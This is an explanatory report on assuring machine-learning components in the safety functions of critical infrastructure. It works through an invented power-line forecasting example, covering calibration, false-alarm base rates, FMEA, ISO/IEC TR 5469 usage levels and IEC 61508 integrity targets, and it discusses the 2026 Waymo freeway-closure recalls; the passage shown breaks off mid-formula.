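# Assuring probabilistic components in the automated decision systems of critical infrastructure

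## What a probabilistic component is and what assurance must show

Critical infrastructure consists of the systems a country cannot do without for long, such as power grids, water works, railways and telephone networks. According to OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things*, the American government's Presidential Policy Directive 21 defines it as physical or virtual systems whose loss would seriously harm national security, the economy, public health or safety. About 80 percent of the owners and operators are private companies.

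Computers control most of this equipment, and some of their software is now built with machine learning. Engineers fit a *learned model* to past data instead of writing its rules by hand. Such a model may forecast demand or spot a failing pump very well, but it is sometimes wrong, and nobody can tell from its code when it will be. A learned model is one kind of *probabilistic component*, which is a system part whose output is a probability, comes from a random draw, or is correct only with a frequency that statistics can estimate. Assurance means showing, with evidence an outsider can check, that a system containing such a part is safe enough for a stated use.

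### Operational technology and the AI already in it

*Operational technology* (OT) refers to the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, as distinct from office information technology. It includes industrial control systems, fire control systems and door access systems. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, surveys where AI is used in OT. It uses the Purdue Model, a common way of dividing an industrial network into levels, from the sensors on the equipment up to the corporate offices.

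| Level | What sits there | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training predictive models |
| 1, local controllers | Small industrial computers that regulate one process | Lightweight pre-trained models for anomaly detection, load balancing or holding a known safe state |
| 2, local supervision | Control-room screens and the supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems behind them | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
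| 3, site-wide supervision | Databases of past measurements, production management | Maintenance prediction, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5, business networks | Corporate computing | Language models and software agents for office work, threat detection, analysis of exported plant data |

According to CISA, predictive models predominate at levels 0 to 3, while large language models (the technology behind chatbots) are typically used at levels 4 and 5. That was usual practice at the end of 2025, but the division is already blurred. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* presents eGridGPT, a language-model project for grid operators that includes a tool for applying a locally hosted AI model to control-system alarms. OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* describes a panel at a 2026 power engineering conference that discussed the generative AI now running in control rooms.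 OATI sells grid software, so its page is weak evidence of how well such tools work, but it does suggest that control rooms are using them.

Much of what utilities do with AI in 2026 is routine. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) lists maintenance prioritisation and demand forecasting, and reports that uneven or unauditable outputs hold back wider use. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes machine learning as decision support, in which the software makes recommendations and the operator decides. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding more such tools, including real-time support for operators. PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, held its first summit on applying AI to its own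 work only in October, according to *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026).

Regulators have barely begun to count these systems. New York's regulator launched an audit of AI use at gas, water and electric utilities on 17 September 2026 (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). Utilities must file twice a year, starting within 60 days, and state whether each model is classical machine learning or generative AI (The News International, 2026, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*). King (2026), in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, lists facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service as uses.

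*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper of 3 December, makes a large claim compared with that list. It argues that AI is becoming essential to managing the grid, transport and communications, and that adoption is outrunning the safeguards. It adds that AI in turn depends on power, water and telecommunications. It also predicts that AI will gradually displace human labour, which would leave people fewer chances to intervene in time. The paper contrasts a model failure at a bank, which may send a customer a needless fraud alert, with the failure of an AI-enabled control system at a utility, which may leave customers without power or water. This comparison is fair for models that control equipment, but much less so for a water company's customer-service chatbot. Until inventories like New York's exist, nobody can say with much confidence how many models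 are of either kind.

### A forecast for a 500 MW line

An invented example will make the rest concrete. No utility runs this system, and all its figures are made up.

A transmission line can safely carry 500 MW. Every half hour, a learned model, here a neural network, forecasts the load on the line half an hour ahead. When it forecasts an overload, an automatic function lowers output at power stations whose electricity flows over the line and raises it elsewhere, without an operator's approval. Without intervention, the line would overload in 40 of the year's 17,520 half-hours.

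Overloads occur in only 40 of the year's 17,520 half-hours, or about 0.23 percent, which makes ordinary accuracy figures nearly useless. A broken model that always forecasts a safe 300 MW would miss every overload, yet it would correctly classify 17,480 half-hours, an accuracy of 99.77 percent. Because overloads are so rare, a model that raised a false alarm in just 1 percent of the quiet half-hours would trigger about 175 needless shifts a year, more than four for each real overload. CISA asks operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true ones for this sort of reason.

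The example sits around levels 2 and 3 of the Purdue Model, but it goes further than the AI applications CISA lists at those levels, which alert or recommend. CISA advises caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also advises operators to limit such control where no human is in the loop. The line is harder to assess than most of the cases in the 2026 reports.

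### Three meanings of "probabilistic"

Suppose the line model gave a 12 percent chance of overload in the next half hour. No single outcome can prove that forecast wrong, since it allows for both an overload and a quiet half hour. An assessor can test the model's *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, by checking whether overloads occurred in about 12 of every 100 half hours that got a 12 percent forecast. But a well-calibrated model can still be of little use. A model that stated 0.23 percent for every half hour of the year would match the overall frequency of overloads but never identify a dangerous evening. Someone must also choose the probability at which the function acts.

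Suppose a language model takes the forecaster's place, reading alarms and weather reports and writing advice. It generates text by drawing each successive piece from a probability distribution. CISA notes that engineers usually build in this randomness so that the same input does not always produce the same response. Here the randomness is inside the system, and an assessor can measure it by repeating the same question many times. If each independent draw has a 95 percent chance of giving the right advice on some input, a majority vote of three draws is right about 99.3 percent of the time.

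CISA says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT) because their reliability is doubtful. For example, they can fabricate plausible but false answers. Removing the randomness from sampling would not solve this problem, because a model that gave a false answer would then repeat it whenever it received the same input.

The neural network in the example makes no random draws. Its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, stay fixed once training ends. The network is a function f that takes inputs x (recent loads, weather, the hour of the day) and computes a forecast f(x) by a fixed sequence of arithmetic. The same x gives the same f(x) every time, apart from tiny rounding differences on some parallel hardware.

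It still counts as a probabilistic component, because no specification or proof guarantees that f(x) lies close to the load that actually arrives. What an assessor can hope to establish is a frequency, such as

P( |Y − f(X)| > 20 MW ),

the probability that the true load Y differs from the forecast by more than 20 MW when X and Y vary as they do in real use. Part of the variation comes from the *operational profile*, meaning how often each kind of input occurs. Part comes from whatever moves the load without showing up in the inputs, so that two half-hours with identical x can end at different loads. All of the chance is in the world the network meets.

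Ten thousand runs on one recorded half-hour give the assessor only one result, and a majority vote among three copies of the network does not help, because all three make the same error. Estimating the error frequency requires many different half-hours, sampled as they would occur in real use. The frequency also depends on the usage profile and changes when that profile changes, even if the network does not. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that AI built for statistically representable uncertainty struggles with cascading failures and crises that exceed its training assumptions. An error rate measured in ordinary winters is weak evidence of how the network will perform on an evening when two neighbouring lines have tripped. A claim about the network must therefore specify an *operating envelope*, the conditions under which the claim is supposed to hold.

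Real components can mix these properties. A fixed network that outputs an overload probability gives repeatable results but still needs a calibration test. New York's question about classical or generative models roughly separates repeatable systems from sampled ones, but it does not establish whether the output is a probability.

### The vocabulary of functional safety

Safety engineers had terms for rare failures long before learned models. Many of these terms come from IEC 61508, the basic international standard for electronic safety systems. They also appear in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which is India's adoption of an international technical report on AI.

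A *safety function* brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazard arises. For the line the hazard is overload, and the function is the forecast and the generation shift taken together. A *demand* is an occasion on which the function has to act, so the line produces 40 demands a year. The *probability of failure on demand* (pfd) is the chance that the function fails when a demand occurs. At a pfd of 0.1, four overloads a year get through on average; at 0.01, one gets through about every two and a half years. The broken model with 99.77 percent accuracy gives the function a pfd of 1. (IEC 61508 sorts required reliability into four bands, the safety integrity levels.)

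A *random hardware failure*, such as a relay contact wearing out, happens at an unpredictable time. Adding a second relay helps because the two seldom wear out together. A *systematic failure* has a definite cause in the design, the data or a procedure. It recurs whenever its conditions recur, and only changing that cause removes it. Engineers worried mainly about random failures when safety functions were implemented in hardware, but turned their attention to systematic ones as software spread.

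The errors of a fixed network are systematic failures. If the training data included no heatwave on a public holiday, the forecast may well be wrong on every such day until somebody retrains the model. These errors look random from the control room because hot holidays occur irregularly, so it is reasonable to describe them with a frequency. The network differs from conventional software in where its faults originate. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' text, learned functions follow from data more than from a specification, so a reviewer may have no written requirement for judging a particular forecast to be a mistake.

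Since nobody can remove all such faults, designers add protections around the model. A *guard* is a simpler, separately assured component that checks, limits or overrides the model. For the line, it could be a rule that blocks any shift above a set number of megawatts. The *fallback* is the conventional control, manual operation or shutdown that takes over when the model is not trusted. CISA tells operators to set in advance the thresholds at which a plant reverts to non-AI systems. The *safety case* is the structured argument, supported by evidence, that the whole arrangement is safe enough for a stated use. For the line, its main claim would be that the function misses no more than a stated fraction of demands inside the operating envelope.

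### Three checks before each action

A low probability of failure on demand (pfd) is an average over many demands. At half past five on a given evening, the system has one forecast and one proposed shift of generation, and the average does not show whether either is sound. Three questions therefore need answers while the system runs.

- Is the state right? The control system works from a *state estimate*, its best reconstruction from measurements of which lines are in service and what each one carries.
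- How far off can the prediction be? A *prediction interval*, say 505 to 545 MW, is a range meant to contain the true load with a stated frequency.
- Is the action allowed? An *admissible action* breaks no safety limit, given the present state.

A good answer to one question does not guarantee a good answer to the others. Suppose every meter is correct and the line carries 460 MW. The model forecasts 485 MW, but clouds then cut solar output in the town at the far end. The load reaches 520 MW, 35 MW above the forecast, even though the model started from the correct state.

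On another evening the forecast of 530 MW is accurate, but the state estimate still shows a neighbouring line in service, although a maintenance crew disconnected it an hour ago. The planned shift relies on that line to carry some of the power. The shift still passes the admissibility check because the check uses the same incorrect state estimate.

Even when the state and the forecast are both good, the function may propose to shift 60 MW, half of which would flow over a second line that already carries 280 of its permitted 300 MW. Relieving the first line would then overload the second, which would carry 310 MW. An admissible action is also not necessarily useful. With 460 MW on the first line, doing nothing breaks no limit at that moment, even if the load is rising to 520 MW.

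The three checks can also fail together. One faulty meter may feed the state estimate, the forecast and the limit calculation, which could make all three checks fail. This is called a *common-cause failure*. An assessor who multiplies the three failure probabilities as if they were independent may therefore greatly underestimate the chance of all three failing together.

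## Trace where errors enter the decision

At 17:30 on a January evening, a meter on the invented line reads 470 MW, and the load will reach 515 MW by 18:00 unless the function acts. The reading goes to the control centre. The network combines it with the weather and the hour to produce a forecast, a rule compares the forecast with 500 MW, and a command goes out to the power stations. An assessor can follow this decision and ask what could go wrong at each step.

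Whether anyone would notice an error matters just as much. A dead meter sets off an alarm, and somebody repairs it. An error is *silent* when the output still looks normal, so nobody reacts until the line overloads or an engineer happens to compare records. Most of the errors in this table are silent, at least at first.

| Where it enters | Error | How it shows itself |
|---|---|---|
| Meter and data link | Wrong or late measurement | A missing reading raises an alarm. A frozen one looks like a steady line and is silent. |
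| Training | Unrepresentative data | Silent until the missing conditions arrive, when many forecasts fail together. |
| Requirements | Missing specification | Silent. It surfaces when reviewers cannot agree whether a bad forecast was a fault. |
| Conditions of use | Distribution shift | Silent unless someone compares forecasts with actual loads and sees the gap grow. |
| Stated probabilities | Miscalibration | Silent on any one evening. Only a long record reveals it. |
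| Decision rule | Wrong threshold | Set too low, it causes visible needless shifts. Set too high, it is silent until an overload gets through. |
| Links between systems | Integration and timing faults | A rejected command produces an error message. A command computed from old data does not. |
| Control room | Misreading by operators | Often visible within minutes, because the plant responds to the mistake. |
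| Maintenance | Unnoticed model update | Silent. Alarms become rarer or more frequent for no apparent reason. |

### The 17:30 forecast, step by step

The most awkward training error on this line comes from the operators' successful interventions. Before the function existed, they watched the load and shifted generation by hand on evenings that looked dangerous. The archive therefore shows 490 MW for an evening that was heading for 515 MW, and a network trained on it learns to predict that such evenings will end safely. Testing will not expose the error if the test records come from the same archive. The Bureau of Indian Standards' text lists incorrect labels, meaning wrong answers attached to the training examples, as one of the primary causes of errors in learning.

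Integration faults can be just as hard to see. Suppose the load data switch to summer time in March but the weather feed does not. The network then pairs each load with the temperature from the wrong hour. Every number is plausible and no program reports an error, but the forecasts get slightly worse. CISA warns that differences in communication protocols and data formats make it harder to connect AI to existing equipment.

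A forecast can also be accurate but arrive too late to use. If a busy server delivers the 17:30 forecast of 515 MW at 17:50, only ten minutes are left, and the power stations need 12 to change their output. A lost acknowledgement can make the function send its command twice, which turns a 60 MW shift into a 120 MW shift, though operators will see this quickly.

Setting the threshold at 500 MW leaves no room for the forecast's known error, but this choice usually gets too little scrutiny because 500 MW looks like the obvious place to act. Suppose the forecast is typically off by 10 MW and is as likely to be low as high. When the true load is going to be 501 MW, a function that acts only on forecasts above 500 MW will miss nearly half of the cases, even though nothing has malfunctioned.

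Operators can then undo a correct decision. By 17:50 the shift has reduced the load to 480 MW. An operator sees the lower load, concludes that the alarm was false, and reverses the shift. The line overloads ten minutes later.

### Testing a function that nobody specified

The specification for a conventional protection relay might require it to disconnect a line when the current stays above 1,200 amperes for two seconds. A tester can try 1,190 and 1,210 amperes and mark each result right or wrong, and a reviewer can find the code that implements the requirement. The first verification problem listed in clause 9.2 of ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, is that a learned model has no such specification. The choice of training data and the loss function (the formula that scores errors during training) take its place.

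The loss function is a poor substitute. Average squared error, a common choice, penalises a forecast 30 MW too low exactly as much as one 30 MW too high, although only the low one endangers the line. It also counts every half-hour equally. Suppose retraining cuts the typical (root-mean-square) error in the 17,480 quiet half-hours from 8 to 7 MW, which reduces the total squared error by 17,480 × (64 − 49), or 262,200. If the error in the 40 overload half-hours grew from 10 to 80 MW, that would add only 40 × (6,400 − 100), or 252,000, so the retrained network would have a lower average squared error despite missing most of the overloads.

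An engineer can instead write a statistical requirement, such as "within 20 MW in 99 percent of half-hours". This is worth doing, but no single forecast can breach it, because a 35 MW error may be a defect or may belong to the permitted 1 percent. The engineer can also specify relations between outputs. For example, on a winter evening the forecast should not fall when the temperature drops and everything else stays the same. Software engineers call checking such relations metamorphic testing. It doesn't require knowing the correct forecast, but it covers only the relations that somebody thought to write down.

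Engineers also cannot repair one behaviour of a network without risking changes to the others. In conventional safety software, each hazard has its own countermeasure, which engineers design not to interfere with the rest and can therefore verify separately. If engineers add 200 records of hot public holidays to the line model's training data, retraining may change every weight. The holiday forecasts may improve while the forecasts for cold evenings get worse. After repairing one behaviour, engineers therefore need to retest all the others, including those that passed before.

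Test coverage, a standard measure of how thoroughly software has been tested, also loses most of its meaning for the network. In ordinary programs, the structure of the code roughly matches the structure of the requirements, so a tester who has exercised every branch has learned something about whether the program meets its requirements. A single forecast can run every line of the network's code, so a tester can have full coverage and still know almost nothing about how the network behaves on other inputs.

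The two remaining problems in the clause are apparent unpredictability and drift. Nobody can predict a model's output by inspecting its weights, which weakens testing methods that rely on looking inside a program. Training data reflect the period they come from, so a model can drift and become less accurate after a sound assessment.

The same text offers a partial remedy by tying the test data to the hazard analysis. Every dangerous scenario needs enough diverse data to test it, including its reasonable variations, and the results must stay stable when the input changes slightly. For the line, one scenario would be an overload while a neighbouring line is out of service. Five years of records might contain three such half-hours, in which case the engineers would have to simulate more. Even well-designed data do not guarantee that training produces the intended behaviour.

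Assessors should also check what a supplier means by "validation". In machine learning it usually means checking during development whether training has converged, but in functional safety it means showing that a system meets the needs of its intended use. A supplier who honestly reports a validated model may have done only the development check.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that after all this the line model performs very well, catching 99 percent of the 40 yearly overloads and, as before, raising false alarms in 1 percent of the quiet half-hours. On average, a year would then look like this.

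| | Overload coming | No overload coming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 39.6 | 174.8 | 214.4 |
| No alarm | 0.4 | 17,305.2 | 17,305.6 |
| Total | 40 | 17,480 | 17,520 |

Of about 214 alarms, about 40 are real, or 18.5 percent. The general formula is

P(overload | alarm) = d·b / ( d·b + f·(1 − b) ),

where d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and b the *base rate*, the share of half-hours in which an overload is coming. Here b is 40/17,520, so the small f applies to a group 437 times larger than the one that d applies to. Better detection hardly helps. A model that caught every overload would still give alarms of which only 18.6 percent were real. To make half of the alarms real, the engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to about 0.23 percent.

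They could raise the threshold, but they would then miss more overloads. Suppose acting only above 510 MW cut the false alarms to 40 a year and the detection rate to 90 percent. Nearly half of the alarms would now be real, but the missed overloads would rise from 0.4 to 4 a year.

The base rate also varies through the year. If all 40 overloads fall within 1,000 half-hours of winter peak, and the two error rates are the same all year, about 80 percent of the alarms in that period are real. The other 165 false alarms come outside that period, when no overloads occur. Switching the function off outside the winter peak would avoid these false alarms, but it would also remove protection in cases such as a spring afternoon when maintenance on a neighbouring line pushes extra power onto this one. The past year's 40 overloads may not include such a case.

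The function needs no approval, but suppose operators see each alarm and can suspend the function. They get an alarm about every 41 hours, and more than four in five are false. CISA warns that alarm errors add to operators' mental load, distract them and can lead to further human error. These operators also cannot learn which alarms to trust, because after a successful shift the load stays below 500 MW whether the alarm was real or false. Unless an engineer reconstructs what the load would have been without the shift, operators see 214 interventions a year and no overloads to justify them, and some will start to suspend the function.

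Others may come to trust the model too much. CISA also lists overreliance as a risk, since operators can miss what the AI misses and lose the skill of running the plant by hand. The model misses one overload in about two and a half years, so a person whose job is to catch it gets no practice and has little reason to keep looking.

### Failure modes and effects analysis

*Failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA) turns the trace into a list of things to fix. For each step, a team records how it could fail, what would cause the failure, what would happen next, how anyone would detect it and what to change. Because the forecast has no specification, the team must first decide what counts as a failure. For the line, the team could define a failure by its consequence, as any forecast that leaves the function idle before an overload or makes it act when no overload is coming.

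| Failure | Cause | Effect | Present detection | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meter reading freezes at 455 MW | Data link fails and a relay computer repeats the last value | Forecast stays low and the function does nothing as the load passes 500 MW | None, since 455 MW is plausible | Have the meter itself stamp the time. Reject readings older than two minutes and alert operators |
| Forecasts run 30 MW low on very cold evenings | Archive holds loads that operators had already reduced | Function misses several overloads in one cold spell | None, since the test records share the flaw | Rebuild the original loads from operators' logs, retrain, and count misses on cold evenings separately |
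| Operators suspend the function before a real overload | More than four false alarms for each real one | Line overloads without automatic protection | Control-room log shows the suspension | Tell operators each month which alarms were real. Restore the function automatically after 30 minutes |

The cause column needs detail, as the frozen-meter row shows. If the relay computer adds the time stamp, each repeated 455 MW reading arrives with a new one and passes the check.

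Teams often score severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores to rank the rows. If the frozen meter gets 8 × 4 × 7, or 224, and the cold-evening error gets 8 × 3 × 10, or 240, the two rank almost equally. But the meter may spoil one evening, while the forecasting error will return on every very cold evening until someone retrains the model. If the team had scored the forecasting error's frequency as 2, its product would have been 160 and the meter would have ranked higher. The scores are only ranks, so their product has no clear meaning. The frequency score is especially weak for a learned model because no table of failure rates covers a flawed archive. It is better to estimate how often the triggering conditions occur, here very cold evenings, because the failure is close to certain once they do.

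The cold-evening error arises while engineers build the model. The Bureau of Indian Standards' text includes a process version of FMEA for such errors, applied to offline training. Neither version of FMEA handles combinations of failures well, because each row assumes that everything else works. For example, no row covers a frozen meter on an evening when an operator has already suspended the function.

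### The Waymo freeway closures

Several of these errors may have played a part in two incidents on California freeways in November 2026. On 5 November, three driverless cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). A day later, another Waymo car met highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 while a crew cleared debris. The car edged towards a gap, then rejoined the queue after officers closed it, according to Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, according to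 Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator on 2 July, describes 13 entries into freeway construction zones on just three dates. One occurred on 11 April and five on 19 April, all in Phoenix, where the cars drove past signs that closed the ramps. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked closed lanes. Systematic failures cluster like this in a fleet because the cars run similar software, so when one misjudges a closure, the next to arrive is likely to do the same. An assessor who treated the 13 entries as independent accidents would misjudge both how often the triggering conditions arise and how much harm they can do in one night.

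Waymo restricted freeway driving after the May entries, and by 29 June it had installed new software on every driverless-capable car. Public freeway rides resumed on 29 July, starting in Phoenix (Engadget, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). Eight more closed-lane incidents followed between 1 October and 6 November, presumably including the three cars at Burlingame. On 6 November Waymo issued another update to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but within days three more cars entered coned-off lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). California's regulator told ABC News that the Burlingame entry came despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions (*Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). By the end of November Waymo had recalled all 4,488 vehicles, and its only remedy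 was to keep them off freeways (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

Little is established about the cause. In the July filing, Waymo describes the defect as giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. The first is an error in how the car sets priorities, and the second is an error in how it perceives the road. The June software changed both recognition and priorities, so the remedy does not show which error was responsible. Waymo left the field for the cause blank. For the autumn incidents, Wilkins quotes a description of cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which again covers both steps. The Phoenix closures were planned in advance, and Waymo's remedy included better identification of planned construction zones. That suggests an integration gap as well,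 although Waymo does not describe it as one.

Everything beyond this is conjecture. In June, the vehicle safety specialist Philip Koopman asked in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* whether repairs were so hard because of a switch to end-to-end machine learning, in which one learned system maps sensor data to driving. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a less extreme design, in which the model also produces explicit representations of objects and road features that other software can check while the car drives. But training adjusts all the parts together, so a change made for construction zones could still disturb other behaviour, as one would expect from clause 9.2.

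Koopman's suspicion is therefore reasonable, but the repairs may also have failed for more ordinary reasons. Waymo may have tested the June software on too few kinds of closure, or the autumn closures may have used layouts that the spring ones did not. The car logs would show whether each vehicle detected the cones before driving past them. Replaying the spring and autumn closures on each software version would show whether the June repair had failed, had never covered the autumn layouts, or had worked until a later change undid it.

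## Decide what the component may do and how reliable it must be

An assessor has to settle what the model may do before asking how reliable it must be, because the harm from an error depends on how its output is used. A forecast that is 30 MW too low does little harm if an experienced operator weighs it against other readings, but it may overload a power line if a computer acts on it and nothing else protects the line.

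### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, includes an optional example scheme for deciding the model's role. The scheme's *usage levels* describe how close the AI comes to the safety function. The power-line cases below are invented.

| Usage level | What the AI does | On a power line |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety-related system, which can act on its decisions automatically | A network orders generation shifts, and the line's safety depends on them |
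| A2 | Works inside the safety-related system but cannot make its decisions automatically | A network looks for faulty meters in the protection system |
| B1 | Helps only to develop the safety-related system, and the resulting function can decide automatically | A tool drafts the logic by which a relay disconnects equipment |
| B2 | Helps only to develop the system, with no automatic decisions | A tool searches old hazard analyses for conflicting assumptions |
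| C | Stays outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A forecaster changes how often a relay has to act |
| D | Stays outside, and separation keeps it from having any effect | A forecaster on an isolated computer helps to plan staff holidays |

The scheme also sorts AI into *technology classes* by how well engineers can show that it is safe. Existing functional safety standards are enough for class I. Class II needs additional requirements and methods, which engineers can identify. No adequate methods are known for class III. One component can contain parts from several classes. The software libraries that do a neural network's arithmetic may belong to class I, while the trained network is more likely to be class II or III.

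Engineers can use class I technology at any level under the existing standards. For class II technology at levels A1 to C, they need to apply those standards' risk-reduction methods and meet extra requirements suited to the level. According to the 2024 text, no adequate methods are known for class III at these levels. Engineers can use all three classes at level D because the separation protects the safety function whatever the model does.

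The levels also restrict when a model may learn. At levels A1 to C it may learn only during development, while at level D it may also keep learning in use. A line model that retrained itself every night on the day's loads could therefore fit only level D, where it could not affect safety.

Choosing between class II and class III requires judgement. It is reasonable to put the line network in class II, since it takes a few numerical inputs and produces one number, which engineers can compare with the actual load half an hour later. The case for putting a language model that reads alarms and writes advice in class II is much weaker, because nobody can list all the acceptable answers in advance.

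### The line model in three roles

Suppose a conventional relay also protects the line. It measures the load directly and disconnects a power station within seconds once the load passes 500 MW. This remedy is crude, but it does not need a forecast.

If the model only advises, operators see its forecast and decide whether to shift generation. The model belongs to level C if the relay is reliable enough to protect the line without it. The relay then acts less often when the advice is good and more often when it is bad. But if the safety case relies on the model to warn operators in time, the warning is part of the safety function and the model moves to A2.

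If the model orders shifts itself and a guard blocks any that would break a limit, the system is less safe than it looks, because the guard can stop a harmful shift but cannot order a necessary one. When the model forecasts 485 MW and the actual load is 515 MW, the model orders no shift, so the guard has nothing to check. The model can stay at level C only if the relay handles those missed overloads well enough. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' text, level C includes AI that clearly reduces risk further and whose failure is not critical to keeping risk acceptable. The model cannot qualify for level D, because every shift it orders changes the load that the relay must handle.

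If the company removes the relay, the model and the generation shift become the whole safety function, and the model is at A1. The network and its code may be identical in all three cases, but the safety case relies on them to a different degree in each.

Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), in *AI and Functional safety*, expect AI to be used inside a safety function only in rare cases. They note that it would need extra stages, such as preparing data, training the model and monitoring it for drift, which existing functional safety standards do not cover. They see more promise in AI assistants for repetitive engineering work, such as classifying failures or checking hazard analyses for consistency.

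### Safety integrity levels at 40 demands a year

IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. The measure of reliability depends on how often the safety function has to act. In the 2010 edition, if demands come no more than once a year, each level limits the average probability of failure on demand (pfd). If demands are more frequent, or the function works continuously, each level limits the average number of dangerous failures per hour.

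| Level | Rare demands: pfd | Frequent demands: dangerous failures per hour | Hourly limits as years between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | about 11 to 110 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | about 110 to 1,100 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | about 1,100 to 11,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | about 11,000 to 110,000 |

Each band includes its lower failure limit and excludes its upper one. According to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's third edition, the bands stop at 0.00001 per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour because that is what relatively complex systems can currently achieve.

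The line has 40 demands a year, so the hourly measure applies. Suppose the grid company will tolerate one uncorrected overload in 25 years. The standard does not specify this figure for any application, so the company has to justify it. One failure in 25 years (219,000 hours) is about 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, which falls in SIL 1.

The same 25 years contain 1,000 demands, so the target can also be written as a pfd of 0.001. An assessor who looked up that figure in the column for rare demands would wrongly get SIL 2. The two columns roughly agree at one demand a year, when a pfd of 0.001 means one failure in 1,000 years, but at 40 demands a year the same pfd means one failure in 25 years. The pfd is still easier to use when dividing the target between components, as long as nobody uses it to look up a SIL.

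### Dividing the target between model and relay

The relay fails once in 100 demands, a pfd of 0.01. An overload goes uncorrected only if both the automatic function and the relay fail. If the two fail independently,

0.001 = 0.01 × 0.1,

which leaves the function that depends on the model a budget of 0.1. Of the year's 40 overloads it may miss four. The relay then has to deal with those four and fails on 0.04 of them a year, or one in 25 years. A meter shared by the model and the relay would undermine the multiplication.

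The network's forecast can use only part of a budget of one miss in ten, because other failures also cause misses. Faulty or late data might account for 0.01, commands that reach the power stations too late for another 0.01, and periods when operators have suspended the function for 0.03. Adding these slightly overstates their combined effect, so the estimate is conservative. That leaves 0.05 for the forecast, which must therefore lead to action on at least 95 percent of overloads. The 510 MW threshold, with its 90 percent detection rate, would meet the budget of 0.1 only if nothing else caused misses.

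The budget also determines the usage level. If the model failed completely, the relay would have to handle all 40 overloads and would miss one about every two and a half years, ten times as often as the company tolerates. Keeping the risk acceptable therefore depends on the model, so it cannot be at level C. Because it acts automatically, it belongs to A1. A relay that failed only once in 1,000 demands would meet the target on its own, and the model could then drop to level C. The company can therefore either buy better conventional protection or prove that the neural network catches enough overloads.

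The function on its own does not reach any SIL. Four misses a year are about 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, roughly 46 times the upper limit for SIL 1. The standard still covers it, because IEC's draft excludes a system that needs less than SIL 1 only if that system can also meet the tolerable risk on its own, and this one needs the relay to do that.

A pfd also covers only missed overloads, so the team needs a separate limit for needless shifts. Suppose the model orders 175 needless shifts a year, and one in 1,000 of them causes an overload on a neighbouring line. That is 0.175 overloads a year, more than four times the 0.04 that the company allows on the first line.

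### Turning the target into a test score

Engineers do not usually measure a pfd for software. According to IEC's draft, the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified, but a developer may still claim that a safety function meets its numerical target if the work meets all the standard's requirements. This works poorly for a learned model because the prescribed methods do not fully fit it, so its developers need another way to connect the target with evidence.

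*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through an example for an aircraft. Pai, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, considers a camera system that looks for no-entry signs while the aircraft taxis and warns the crew. Because pilots remain the main protection, a failure counts as minor, and aviation guidance allows it a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour. A *fault tree*, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure, allocates 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to the sign detector. An aircraft meets an average of two signs per flight, so this is halved to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

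The detector gets 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and it confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If p is the chance of a miss in one image, and the misses are independent,

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12,

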